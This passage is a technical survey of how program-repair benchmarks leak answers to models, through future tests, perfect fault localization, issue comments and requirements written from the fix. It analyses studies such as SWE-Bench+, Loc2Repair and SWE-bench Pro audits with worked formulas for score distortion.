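### Continuous-integration failures

Kabadi and colleagues avoided future tests by building a new benchmark from failures like the one in HikariCP. They searched the histories of 91 Java projects for a build with failing tests followed by a successful one, and found 9,404 candidate patches. They excluded patches that changed tests or files in other languages, as well as failures they could not reproduce, which left 102 bugs from 40 projects. The filtering took about 900 hours of work.

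The failing tests for these bugs give less precise information than those in Defects4J. Of the methods that the tests call directly, an average of 2.6% needed repair, compared with 8.8% in Defects4J. The tests also had about 30% fewer identifiers, such as variable and function names, in common with the fix. (The paper describes them as close to 70% less similar, but its averages are 0.426 and 0.604 shared identifiers per bug, and the first is about 70% of the second.)

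Kabadi and colleagues ran five older repair tools on the 102 bugs and compared the results with published ones for 224 Defects4J bugs. On average, a tool patched 2.16% of the new bugs and 16.96% of the Defects4J bugs. The paper's introduction describes this as an eightfold fall in the rate of correct patches, while its conclusion puts the difference at six times. But the percentages count every bug for which a tool found a plausible patch, meaning one that passed the tests whether or not it was correct, so they don't show how the rate of correct patches changed.

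The average also conceals large differences between tools:

| Tool | Defects4J bugs patched | Continuous-integration bugs patched |
|---|---|---|
| jGenProg | 12.05% | 3.92% |
| jKali | 9.82% | 3.92% |
| Arja | 26.34% | 0% |
| RSRepair | 19.64% | 0% |
| Cardumen | Not included | 2.94% |

For jGenProg the fall is about threefold. The much larger average depends heavily on Arja and RSRepair, which patched none of the new bugs.

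Leakage is only one possible reason for the gap, because the two benchmarks contain different bugs. All 102 new bugs are regressions. They had an average of 15.39 failing tests, compared with 2.37 in Defects4J, and these tests may run a large part of the program. This enlarges the area a tool must search, and it could happen even if none of the Defects4J tests contained information from the fix. The size of the fixes doesn't explain the gap, since developers changed an average of 5.05 lines per bug in the new benchmark and 6.43 in Defects4J.

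The tools may also be better adapted to Defects4J. Liu and colleagues tried and failed to run three repair systems on Bugs.jar and Bears, partly because the systems' scripts relied on Defects4J's configuration. A tool that works poorly on unfamiliar projects would score lower on any new benchmark, regardless of when developers wrote its tests.

Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, give further evidence that regressions are difficult for older tools. They collected 200 regression bugs in Java and Python. Six traditional tools, including versions of GenProg, Kali, Cardumen and Arja, fixed none of the Java bugs, while the best language-model approach fixed 18. These results suggest that the type of bug explains part of the gap that Kabadi and colleagues reported, but they do not show how much.

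A regression also comes with a legitimate clue that other bugs may lack, the change that introduced it. This change existed before the fix, so a repair tool could use it in practice if the tool could identify it. Ho and colleagues found that adding the change to the prompt increased successful repairs by a factor of 1.6, to 39 of the 200 bugs. The older tools in Kabadi and colleagues' study did not use it.

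Isolating the leak requires running the same tools on the same bugs with both kinds of test, as Just and colleagues did. Kabadi and colleagues' benchmark instead gives a realistic estimate of how often these tools can respond to a continuous-integration failure, whatever the reason for their lower scores.

### Hidden tests

A future test is legitimate for scoring if neither the test nor its results reach the model before the patch is final. Evaluations based on SWE-bench normally withhold both, though models can still write their own tests, as they did in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026). Defects4J supplies the triggering tests with the buggy version, so researchers who want to hide them have to remove them.

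Hiding a test prevents it from leaking the fix but does not make it fair. A hidden test that required JacksonCore's count to be 8,534 could reject a good hash function that produced a different count. According to *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), the human review behind SWE-bench Verified filtered out 68.3% of its sample because of unfair tests, unclear issues or other quality concerns. Other tests are too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites earlier work in which agents passed 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without resolving the issue.

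Some researchers deliberately reveal the tests to the model. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. The system solved 94.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it was given the normally hidden tests. It solved 68.0% when it had to write its own tests to reproduce the issue, so the first score would be a misleading forecast for users who supply only an issue.

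Han and colleagues present the score as evidence of what the system can do when a person supplies the tests. Such tests are available at deployment if the person writes them before the fix. The SWE-bench tests are an imperfect substitute because they come from the same pull requests as the fixes and may specify the solution more precisely than tests written in advance.

The study also suggests that a valid failing test can be very useful even if its author has not seen the fix. The system solved 93.3% of the tasks for which all its own tests correctly reproduced the issue, almost the same rate as with the developers' tests. But those tasks may have been easier than the rest, and Han and colleagues could identify them only by running the generated tests against the reference patch.

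## Telling the model where the bug is

A failing test helps a repair tool search for the fault. In many experiments, researchers deliberately skip this search and tell the model where the developers made their edit, a set-up known as perfect fault localization. It becomes oracle leakage when they or their readers treat the resulting score as the rate at which the model would repair reported bugs.

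### Reading the location off the patch

Benchmarks usually store the reference patch as a diff, a text that lists the changed lines with a little of the code around them. For the calendar bug, it might look like this:

```diff
--- src/Dates.java
+++ src/Dates.java
@@ -83,3 +83,3 @@ Date add_months(Date date, int n)
     int month = date.month + n;
-    int day = date.day;
+    int day = Math.min(date.day, lastDay(year, month));
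     return new Date(year, month, day);
```

The top two lines name the file. The line with the @ signs gives the position and the function. The minus sign marks the old line, number 84, and the plus sign marks its replacement. A short script can copy everything except the replacement into the model's prompt.

How much this helps depends on the level of detail. A harness can name the file, which may still contain thousands of lines. It can paste in only the function `add_months`. Or it can mark line 84 with a comment such as "buggy line", or cut the line out and ask the model to fill the gap. (Some repair models also learn from code marked in this way.)

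Marking the faulty line also gives the model a hint about the fix. The calendar library's maintainer could have made the series skip to 31 March, but that change would probably belong in the code that builds the series. A model told to edit line 84 is therefore more likely to choose 28 February, as the maintainer did.

Real bugs often have several possible repair locations too. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, compared patches that passed the tests and that the same model wrote for the same bug under different conditions. The patches changed different lines in 39.3% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 44.7% on Defects4J. Of the reference patches, 20.0% in SWE-bench Verified and 28.8% in Defects4J only insert new lines. For these bugs, the developers corrected no existing line, so the "location" is where they chose to add code.

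### How known locations became standard

Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues (2018), in *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!*, drew attention to what they called fault localization bias. They examined 14 repair tools that researchers had ranked by the number of Defects4J bugs each fixed. The tools started from different information. HDRepair, for example, began with the faulty method, while most of the others searched the whole program using Ochiai scores. Even among those, the version of the software that recorded test coverage made a difference. Ochiai included a faulty line somewhere in its ranking for 263 of the 395 bugs with the older version and 321 with the newer one.

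To measure the effect of a known location, Liu and colleagues built kPAR, a simple tool that tries six common kinds of fix, and ran it with four levels of knowledge:

| What kPAR knew about the location | Bugs with a patch that passed the tests | Bugs correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Ochiai ranking | 49 | 18 |
| The file | 48 | 22 |
| The method | 49 | 23 |
| The line | 55 | 36 |

Given the faulty file, kPAR correctly fixed four more bugs. For two of them, the ordinary ranking had placed the faulty line so low that kPAR ran out of time. For the other two, kPAR had stopped after finding an incorrect patch elsewhere that passed the tests. Given the faulty line, kPAR fixed another 13 bugs, including seven whose faulty line did not appear in the Ochiai ranking.

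When given the buggy lines, kPAR, a basic tool, beat every published result, including that of SimFix, which correctly fixed 34 bugs after locating them itself. Even kPAR's lower figure of 18 depended on future tests. When a 2021 review removed those tests, kPAR correctly fixed only three bugs.

SWE-bench gave language models a similar problem in 2023. Its repositories were too large to fit in a prompt, so Jimenez and colleagues had to select files. In one setting, a standard keyword search picked files whose wording resembled the issue. In another, called "oracle" retrieval, the model received the files that the reference patch edits. Claude 2, the best model in the original comparison, resolved 1.96% of the issues with keyword search and 4.8% with the oracle files. Jimenez and colleagues published both scores and acknowledged that the oracle setting was less realistic, since an engineer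 starting work on an issue does not know which files will need to change.

Later work on Defects4J has often reported results only for the more favorable condition, in which the repair tool is given the bug's location. *A Deep Dive into Large Language Models for Automated Bug Localization* (2024) notes that many repair methods based on deep learning assume known bug locations. In *PRACREPAIR* (2026), Cheng, Liu and colleagues described perfect fault localization as the "standard" setting for comparing repair tools.

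### The end-to-end formula

A tool in use has to find the location before it can repair the bug, and it will sometimes be wrong. Its overall success rate is

repair rate = P(location right) × P(repair if right) + P(location wrong) × P(repair if wrong)

Suppose a localization tool finds the right function for 40% of bugs. The model repairs 60% of bugs when it receives the right function and 10% when it receives the wrong one, perhaps by noticing the mistake or finding another fix. Deployed with this tool, the model repairs 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30%, of bugs. An experiment with perfect fault localization always gives the model the right function, so it measures a repair rate of 60%, twice the rate in deployment.

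Subtracting the deployed rate from the reported one gives the distortion:

D = P(location wrong) × [P(repair if right) − P(repair if wrong)]

Here that is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percentage points. The distortion is small if the localization tool is nearly always right, or if a wrong location does little harm, which could be true of a model that can search the repository itself.

This calculation assumes that the bugs a tool can locate are no easier to repair than the others, but they usually are easier. Shi and colleagues tested 18 combinations of localization method, model and benchmark. In all 18, the model working without any hint repaired more of the bugs whose location the method ranked first than of those whose location it missed.

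Suppose the 60% average in the example consists of 80% for bugs the tool can locate and about 47% for the rest. The deployed rate is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38%. If we don't know how much the bugs that are easy to locate overlap with those that are easy to repair, the deployed rate could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. The formula shows why a score with perfect locations can mislead, but measuring the size of the error requires a run with a real localization method.

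### Repair with and without marked lines

Cheng and colleagues made such a comparison for PracRepair, a system in which a language model reads a record of the failing execution and answers diagnostic questions before it writes a patch. Of the 391 bugs in one version of Defects4J, PracRepair with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correctly fixed 139 (35.5%) when it received the exact statements to change and 105 (26.9%) when it did not, so D is 8.7 percentage points.

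In these experiments, PracRepair lost more fixes without the exact bug location (34) than without either of the features the paper was testing. It lost 19 without the execution records and 24 without the whole stage that gathers information about the program.

Even the lower figure probably depends on some privileged information. Cheng and colleagues write that PracRepair records what happens inside "the buggy function" and then asks the model to rewrite it. They say they withheld the exact location of the buggy statements, but they do not describe a step that finds the function. The system also uses the tests that trigger each bug. The figure of 105 is best read as a result without line locations, and a user who has only a bug report might see a lower rate.

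The ranking of tools stayed the same in this case. Without perfect locations, an earlier system, ThinkRepair, fell from 98 correct fixes to 80, and PracRepair's lead over it shrank from 41 bugs to 25. But comparing results across the two conditions would be misleading. ChatRepair's published score of 114 with perfect locations is higher than PracRepair's 105 without them, even though PracRepair fixed more bugs when both had the locations.

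Rankings do not always survive. Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Program Repair*, collected 640 incorrect C++ programs from AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest site, and paired each with a correct program by the same contestant. They compared the two versions to find the changed lines. In one condition they marked those lines. In another they marked only the hunk, the block of code that contains the change and a few lines around it. In the last they marked nothing. Two repair methods, both using the DeepSeek-V3.2 model, gave these results:

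| Location given | CodeCorrector | ChatRepair |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | 295 (46.1%) | 292 (45.6%) |
| Hunk | 179 (28.0%) | 237 (37.0%) |
| None | 112 (17.5%) | 205 (32.0%) |

The two methods repair about the same number of bugs when the buggy lines are marked, but ChatRepair repairs nearly twice as many when they aren't. A researcher who tested only with marked lines would have found no reason to prefer ChatRepair.

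These programs are much smaller than a typical software project, and the model could see the whole program in every condition, so it did not have to search a repository. The fixes were also small, because Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues excluded any that changed more than five lines. The large distortion, 28.6 points for CodeCorrector and 13.6 for ChatRepair, therefore comes entirely from telling the model where the bug was in code it already had.

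Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues also conclude that location marks matter less for complicated bugs, but the evidence is mixed. When they classified bugs by the number of different kinds of edit in the fix, removing the marks cut the odds of repair by about two-thirds for the simplest bugs and by 44% for the most complex. The effect for the most complex bugs was not statistically significant, and that group had only 83 bugs. The pattern was less clear when they classified bugs by the number of places and lines changed. Removing the marks reduced the odds by about as much for bugs with several separate one-line changes as for bugs with a single one-line change.

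### Agents that search for themselves

An agent is a language model that can run commands, open files and decide what to do next. It can search for the bug itself, so it depends less on being told the location in its prompt than a model that must write a patch from the code it receives.

In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with 61 combinations of file, function and line information. The model had no tools and could not explore the repository. Providing the right files mattered most and improved results 15- to 17-fold.

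Al Awad and Ivanov (2026), in *Loc2Repair*, gave file names to agents instead. The agents could open and edit any file, so the names served only as suggested starting points. Three models attempted every task under four conditions:

| Files named in the prompt | Tasks resolved, average of three models |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7% |
| Predicted by a small Qwen model | 48.9% |
| Predicted by a small Gemma model | 49.1% |
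| Taken from the reference patch | 52.4% |

Giving these agents the true file names improved their results by a factor of about 1.2. All three models gained between 6.6 and 9.2 percentage points.

The distortion is 7.7 points for an agent that would otherwise receive no hint, but 3.3 to 3.5 points for a product that includes one of the small prediction models. Those models ranked a correct file first in only 61% to 65% of tasks, but their hints produced more than half the benefit of perfect hints.

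Across the three models, supplying the true file names turned 230 failures into successes and 114 successes into failures. Some of the new failures are probably due to chance, since an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. An experiment with few tasks could easily miss or exaggerate a leak of this size.

### Predicted locations, true locations and causes

Shi and colleagues tested hints for agents more broadly. They used three newer models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) in a simple framework that gives the agent only a command line. Three localization methods supplied hints for SWE-bench Verified, and three others for all 854 Defects4J bugs. Pairing each method with each model gave 18 settings, which they compared with the same agents working without hints.

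The predicted locations did not help. They changed the success rate by between −4.45 and +0.40 percentage points, and the change was negative in 17 of the 18 settings. These results give good reason to doubt that the predicted locations improved repair, but they do not establish that the locations did harm, because none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

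The agents rarely needed help to find the right file. In 88.6% to 99.4% of runs without hints, they opened a file that the reference patch edits. With hints, they reached one up to about two steps sooner on average. When every suggested file was wrong, the agents still usually began with one of them. How often they then found a correct file depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek-v4 Flash did so in most of these cases, and in 95.9% of them in one setting, while Gemini's rate fell as low as 34.8%.

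One of the settings shows why the terms of the end-to-end formula need care. OrcaLoca, a method that uses a language model to search the repository, suggested locations to GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Quality of OrcaLoca's suggestions | Tasks | Repaired without hints | Repaired with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct location ranked first | 351 | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| Correct location ranked lower | 43 | 58.1% | 55.8% |
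| No correct location | 106 | 60.4% | 48.1% |

Correct hints raised the repair rate by less than one point, and wrong ones lowered it by about 12. The last column shows a 32-point gap between tasks with correct and wrong hints, but most of that gap exists without any hints, because the tasks where OrcaLoca located the bug correctly were easier.

Predicted hints may have worked better in *Loc2Repair* because of its time limit. Al Awad and Ivanov counted a task as unresolved if the agent did not finish within 30 minutes, and runs without hints averaged 11 to 16 minutes. A hint that saves time can turn an unfinished run into a success. The two studies also used different models and kinds of hint, so the time limit is only a possible explanation.

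Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna information from the reference patch to find out how much a perfect hint could help. They supplied the edited files, the edited functions or classes, or a description of the bug's cause. An agent that could see the patch wrote each description and was told not to mention the location or the fix. They repeated the experiment with issues that an agent had rewritten, removing direct clues to the location but keeping the description of the problem.

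| Information from the reference patch | Original issues | Issues without location clues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 68.4% |
| Files | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Functions or classes | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| Cause | 77.8% | 75.4% |
| Functions or classes, and cause | 80.0% | 81.4% |

Naming the correct files added 0.8 points (four tasks out of 500) with the original issues and 4.0 points with the rewritten ones. The agent apparently gained little from the file names with the original issues because many of those issues already pointed to the right code. The same leak would therefore inflate scores more on a benchmark with vaguer reports.

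Telling the model the cause of a bug helped more than telling it the location on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multimodal, whose issues include images. On Multimodal, giving the cause raised the success rate from 33.3% to 40.0%, while naming the functions or classes raised it only to 35.2%. The pattern did not hold on 221 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, whose fixes are larger and usually span several files. There, naming the functions or classes raised the rate from 50.2% to 53.8%, giving the cause raised it to 52.9%, and adding the cause to the location gave no further benefit. Each condition had only one run per task, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

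For a capable agent working from an informative issue, then, leaking the file names may barely change the success rate, but it can still distort other results. Supplying the correct files reduced the tokens (units of text) that GPT-5.6 Luna processed during repair by 17.4% with the original issues and by 35.9% with the rewritten ones. A paper that supplied the files and reported the cost per repair would understate the agent's cost, because finding the files also uses tokens. In 13 of the 18 settings with predicted hints, localization and repair together used more tokens than repair without hints.

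Memorization could also make the leak look smaller than it would be on new bugs. If an agent has memorized where developers fixed a well-known bug, giving it the location doesn't help. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that both main benchmarks may overlap with the models' training data. SWE-bench Pro uses repositories chosen to reduce this risk, and naming the files there helped slightly more, by 1.8 points.

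### Checking that the location is what helped

A model may score higher when given the bug's location for reasons other than the location itself. The hint may have confined the model to a small edit, or the model may have succeeded because it had another try. In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, Jha (2026) designed an experiment to separate these explanations.

Three models of 26 to 32 billion parameters wrote solutions to Python programming problems, and 488 of their solutions failed. Where test results allowed it, Jha used Ochiai scores to identify the most suspicious lines in a failed solution. The models then had 16 attempts at each of the following:

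- replacing the suspicious lines
- replacing an equally long stretch of code chosen at random elsewhere in the program, as a placebo
- writing a fresh solution without seeing the failed one

Replacing the suspicious lines succeeded in 4.3% of attempts and the placebo in 1.1%. Jha treats this difference as suggestive evidence that the location mattered, but it was not statistically significant for any single model after correction. Fresh solutions succeeded in 10.1% of attempts. In almost half of the attempts to replace the suspicious lines, the model wrote the same code again, probably because the surrounding code led it back to its original answer.

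Fresh attempts cost about 17 times as many generated tokens, but they remained ahead whenever the budget allowed at least one. They make less sense for a large project, where nobody would rewrite the whole program to fix one bug. The placebo is easier to carry over. A study of file hints could give some agents the name of a random file, which would show whether the correct name helps more than an arbitrary place to start. (Deliberately wrong locations can also help to detect memorization, which is a separate use.)

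Jha also counted how often the method could be used. The tests a user could see provided a usable location for only 44 of the 488 failures (9.0%). The largest group, 212 failures, passed every visible test, so Ochiai had no failing test to work from. A stronger suite that included hidden tests raised the total to 177 failures (36.3%).

The hidden tests are privileged information, and Jha presents the result with them as an upper bound. The repair comparison also depends on them because it used those 177 failures. Among the 44 failures that a user could have located, neither the advantage over the placebo nor the disadvantage against fresh attempts was statistically significant after correction.

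The 9.0% figure limits P(location right), the first term of the end-to-end formula. If a tool relies on visible failing tests, this term cannot exceed the share of bugs that make such a test fail. An experiment that supplies a location for every failure does not account for this limit. The exact percentage applies to errors that models made in short programs. A tool that can also read a user's bug report may find a location without any failing test.

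### What a known location can establish

Perfect fault localization has legitimate uses. Liu and colleagues recommended it in 2018 for judging new ways of writing patches, so that a good method doesn't fail just because a separate localization tool sent it to the wrong place. For claims about practical use, they recommended testing the whole process without assumptions about localization accuracy.

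Supplying the bug's location also lets researchers estimate how much repair could improve with better localization. A low estimate is especially informative. Given the exact lines, kPAR still failed to fix 359 of 395 bugs correctly. In *Loc2Repair*, 714 of 1,500 attempts failed even with the correct files. Better localization alone would not have solved most of those problems, and researchers can learn this only by supplying the location.

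Such a result is often called an upper bound, although a model might exceed it. The location taken from the developers' patch may steer a model away from an equally good repair elsewhere, and a localization method that also explained the cause might do better than the location alone. The bound also applies only to the model and repair method in the experiment. CodeCorrector and ChatRepair performed almost equally with marked lines, but that is little evidence of how they compare when the location is unknown.

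A paper that uses perfect fault localization should say so next to the score, in the abstract as well as in the description of the method. It should specify whether the model received the buggy file, function or line, and state that this location came from the reference patch. For example, "PracRepair fixes 139 of 391 bugs" is incomplete. An accurate version would be "Given the failing tests and the exact statements that the developers changed, PracRepair with GPT-3.5 correctly fixed 139 of 391 bugs."

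If the paper also makes a claim about practical use, it needs a second score for the same bugs, with the location left out or predicted by a named tool. The two scores belong in separate columns, and only the second should be compared with the scores of systems that find the bug themselves. If the second score is missing, the first should be labeled a patch-writing rate for bugs with known locations.

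## Bug reports and task prompts that give away the fix

Even when a harness withholds the location of the fix, the text describing the task can reveal it, or the whole correction. Much of this text comes from web pages that people keep updating after developers fix the bug.

### The text of a repair task

Some benchmarks supply only the title and body of a bug report, and others add several further kinds of text:

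| Text | Usual origin | Does it exist before the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Issue title and body | The user who reports the bug | Yes, apart from later edits |
| Comments on the issue | Users and maintainers, sometimes over years | Only the earlier ones |
| Security advisory | The maintainers or a vulnerability database | Often not, since many appear together with the fixed release |
| Crash trace, which lists the function calls leading to a crash | The user's machine or a diagnostic tool | Yes, if someone can reproduce the crash |
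| Proof of concept (PoC), an input or small program that triggers a vulnerability | The reporter, or a researcher building the benchmark | Only if the reporter or another user wrote it |
| Build and test instructions | The project's documentation, or the benchmark's own scripts | Usually |
| Written requirements | The people building the benchmark, often with the fix in front of them | Usually not |

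### The SWE-Bench+ audit

The best-known study of this problem is *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), which audited SWE-agent running OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading open-source system on SWE-bench. The leaderboard's files listed 286 of the 2,294 tasks as solved, about one in eight, and the test logs confirmed 251 of them. Three reviewers compared each of the 251 patches with the reference patch and read each task's bug report and discussion on GitHub.

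In 82 cases (32.67%), the reviewers found the solution in the report or the comments. One report for SymPy, a mathematics library, contained the exact code needed. In another 78 cases, the patch was wrong, incomplete or in an unrelated place, and weak tests had let it through. Aleithan and colleagues removed both groups and put the system's real success rate at 3.97%, down from 12.47%. Less than half of that fall comes from solutions in the text:

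| Successes counted | Tasks | Share of 2,294 |
|---|---|---|
| All on the leaderboard | 286 | 12.47% |
| Those that the test logs confirm | 251 | 10.94% |
| Without solutions in the report or comments | 169 | 7.37% |
| Also without patches that passed weak tests | 91 | 3.97% |

Aleithan's master's thesis (2025) revised the count to 84 cases and the final rate to 4.58%. Of the 84 cases, 57 stated the solution and 27 hinted at it. The difference between a solution and a hint is small. One report for Django, a web framework, names the function to change and the value to add to it, and the thesis classes this report as a hint.

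The thesis also found that 43 of the 112 SWE-bench Verified issues SWE-agent resolved contained a solution or hint. The human reviewers of SWE-bench Verified had not checked whether issues revealed too much.

### How much the suggestions helped

Subtracting the 82 cases assumes that the model would have failed every one of them without the suggestion. The thesis tested this assumption with another system, AutoCodeRover running GPT-4o. Of the 94 issues it had solved, 64 contained a solution or a hint. Aleithan deleted that text by hand and reran the system, which still solved 39 of the 64.

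Even the loss of 25 probably overstates the effect of the suggestions. All 64 issues were past successes, and the thesis does not include a second run with the original text, which would have shown how many fail by chance. The deletions also included descriptions of the expected behavior, which an ordinary bug report should contain.

The thesis concludes that direct solutions helped the system most, because it solved 11 of 16 such issues (69%) after the deletion, compared with 25 of 45 (56%) for issues with only hints. But these are success rates without the leaked text, so the higher rate means that the system lost less when the solution disappeared. The groups are also too small to establish a difference. (With the three issues that contained both, of which the system solved one, they add up to 37 successes, not 39.)

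A fairer correction would remove the affected tasks from the failures as well as the successes. This requires a count over all tasks, which *Agentless* (2024) provides for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. In 4.3% of these tasks the issue description contains the exact reference patch, and in another 9.7% it gives complete steps towards it, which makes about 42 tasks in all. SWE-agent solved 54 of the 300 tasks, and Aleithan and colleagues found a direct solution for 18 of these. If both teams' criteria pick out the same 42 tasks, SWE-agent solved 43% of them and 14% of the others, so removing them would lower its score from 18% to 14%. This is a rough estimate, because the teams used their own criteria and Aleithan and colleagues also counted solutions in the discussion. Part of the difference may also arise because bugs that a user can diagnose are easier to fix.

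A suggested fix can also be wrong. In another 5.0% of the Lite issues, the description proposes a solution that does not match the developers' patch. An evaluation that deleted the correct suggestions and kept the wrong ones would underestimate how well a model does with real reports.

### A suggestion before the fix and a comment after it

The audit groups together text that a user could supply and text that no user could. One of its examples is a Django report about database queries. Django was dropping some sorting instructions because it mistook them for duplicates, which happened when the query ran over several lines. The reporter named the function at fault and suggested a temporary fix, joining the lines before the comparison:

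```python
sql_oneline = ' '.join(sql.split('\n'))
```

The reporter wrote this before any fix existed, so it is deployment-time information.

Suppose a model repairs 60% of bugs when the report suggests a good fix and 20% when it doesn't. On a benchmark where 30% of reports contain such a suggestion, it scores 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 32%. That is an accurate forecast for a project whose users suggest good fixes equally often. A company whose customers never see the source code should expect 20%, because their reports won't contain such suggestions. Publishing the 60% and the 20% separately would solve this problem.

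Suppose that after Friday's merge, the calendar library's maintainer comments on the issue: "Fixed. add_months now limits the day to the last day of the month." A researcher who downloads the page a year later and pastes all of it into the prompt gives the model both the location of the bug and the choice of 28 February. If half of the bugs have a comment like this and the model repairs 90% of those, its score rises from 32% to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.32, or 61%, so the distortion D is 29 percentage points. No group of users would see that rate, because the comments don't exist until the bugs are fixed.

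Some evidence suggests that clues to the fix are about as common in benchmark issues as in ordinary ones. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) reports that 31.7% of 199 benchmark issues contained the name or path of a file that the fix changed, compared with 28.6% of 199 matched control issues. Removing every pair in which either issue had such a clue eliminated almost half of them, and the remaining benchmark issues were much shorter, at 172 words compared with 328. Filtering out clues can therefore make a benchmark less like the reports that developers receive. The comparison covers only file names and paths, so complete suggested fixes might still be more common in benchmarks than elsewhere.

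Whether to keep a reporter's suggestion also depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, says a passing score supports a claim about capability only if the benchmark matches the intended workload and the solution does not depend on exposure to the answer, either before or during the task. An issue with a suggested fix can match the workload but expose the answer during the task. It is suitable for estimating how many reports a tool will resolve, but resolving it is poor evidence that the model can devise a fix itself.

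### Where SWE-bench draws the line

According to the *SWE-bench* paper, a task's text may include only comments created before the first commit of the pull request that fixed the issue. The data files also store early comments in a separate field, `hints_text`, which the paper's own experiments did not use.

Later papers differ on whether models receive the comments on an issue. Aleithan's thesis states that they do. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports a SWE-bench Lite experiment that supplied the issue description but not the hints. Both set-ups are possible because each research team writes its own prompt. The audit's reviewers, however, read the discussion on GitHub, which also shows comments made after the fix, so some of their 82 cases may involve text that SWE-agent never received. The figure is best read as the share of successes whose solution appeared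 on the issue page.

The cut-off does not catch every leak. If the calendar library's maintainer posted Wednesday's diagnosis as a comment, it would pass, because the first commit came on Thursday. But a tool that responds as soon as a report arrives would not have that comment. The rule also relies on a comment's creation date. GitHub lets people edit old reports and comments, so if someone added a solution to Monday's text on Friday, it could still get through.

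### Requirements written from the fix

By 2026, the main concern had moved to newer benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in place of Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. In July, it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken, a figure that covers many kinds of defect.

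SWE-bench Pro adds written requirements and a description of any new interfaces to each problem statement. This creates another route for leakage, because whoever writes the requirements can copy from the reference patch or the hidden tests. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks and found 22 (3.0%) whose main defect was that the instructions gave away the solution or details of the tests.

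One of these tasks came from Tutanota, an encrypted email service. In the original instructions, the agent had to change the error handling around a call to `aes256Decrypt` inside the function `decrypt`. The revised instructions omit the location and specify only which error the application must raise when decryption fails. For every task, Dan and colleagues required the instructions to state any new behavior that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference patch implements it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the patch, then had to solve the task from the revised text.

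Deciding what counts as a leak was hard even with this rule. Engineers rejected 26 of the automated audit's leakage claims, more than they rejected for any other type of defect.

The opposite fault was much more common, with tests in 141 tasks requiring something that the instructions never mentioned. Dan and colleagues discarded 22 of these tasks and repaired 119, mostly by adding to the instructions the exact value, text, ordering or function signature that the tests enforce. In one task, for example, the program had to list an application as "Sample", but the original instructions led agents to write "Sample.app". No system had solved the task before the missing rule was added, and all five systems in the comparison solved it afterwards.

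Such additions make the scoring fair, but they also put information from the fix into the prompt. The same change to the calendar prompt would add the sentence "One month after 31 January 2023 is 28 February 2023", although nobody had decided this on Monday. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the revised benchmark. That score is a reasonable forecast for users who specify the required behavior in the same detail. When users describe only a symptom, the model has to choose the behavior itself, and the benchmark no longer measures how well it does so.

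### Build instructions and proofs of concept

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured the effect of adding build instructions and PoCs to the prompt, using 112 bugs (25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust) from 84 open-source projects. The agent, OpenCode running Claude Sonnet 4.0, had no access to the internet or the later repository history. In the paper's separate case studies, agents found the patch itself through these sources.

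Le and colleagues scored each patch in several ways. The PoC had to run ten times without triggering the vulnerability. The project's existing tests had to pass, and they did for nearly all patches. The patched program also had to pass the developers' tests from the commit that fixed the bug, which were hidden from the agent.

A bug in PHP shows why a patch may stop the PoC but fail the developers' tests. The function `range` crashed when it received a number and an empty list. One possible patch rejects every mixture of text and other types, which prevents the crash. But PHP is supposed to accept `range(9.9, '0')` and convert the text to a number, and the developers' test checks that it does.

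In the first experiment, the prompt either included the scripts that the evaluators used to build and test the project or left the agent to work out the commands. In the second, the agent always had the scripts, and the researchers varied whether it also received the PoC.

| Bugs and added information | PoC stopped, without → with | Developers' tests passed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| C/C++, build and test scripts | 72.0% → 92.0% | 28.0% → 36.0% |
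| Go, build and test scripts | 72.6% → 69.4% | 40.3% → 41.9% |
| Rust, build and test scripts | 80.0% → 84.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% |
| Go, PoC as readable source code | 69.4% → 95.2% | 41.9% → 48.4% |
| C/C++, PoC as a file | 92.0% → 92.0% | 36.0% → 36.0% |

Le and colleagues attribute the first result to differences in how projects are built. Go and Rust have standard build commands that work almost everywhere, while C and C++ projects use many different systems, and an agent can't check its patch if it can't build the program. The explanation is plausible, but the 20-point rise amounts to five more bugs out of 25, with one run per condition. Even if no bug went from success to failure, a standard paired test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

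The evidence that the readable PoC helps is much stronger. With it, the agent stopped 16 more of the 62 Go vulnerabilities, too large an increase to attribute to chance, but only four more patches passed the developers' tests. The PoC's source code shows which function to call and with what values, and the agent can run it to check a patch. The evaluation uses the same program to decide whether the patch passes, so supplying it resembles revealing a hidden test.

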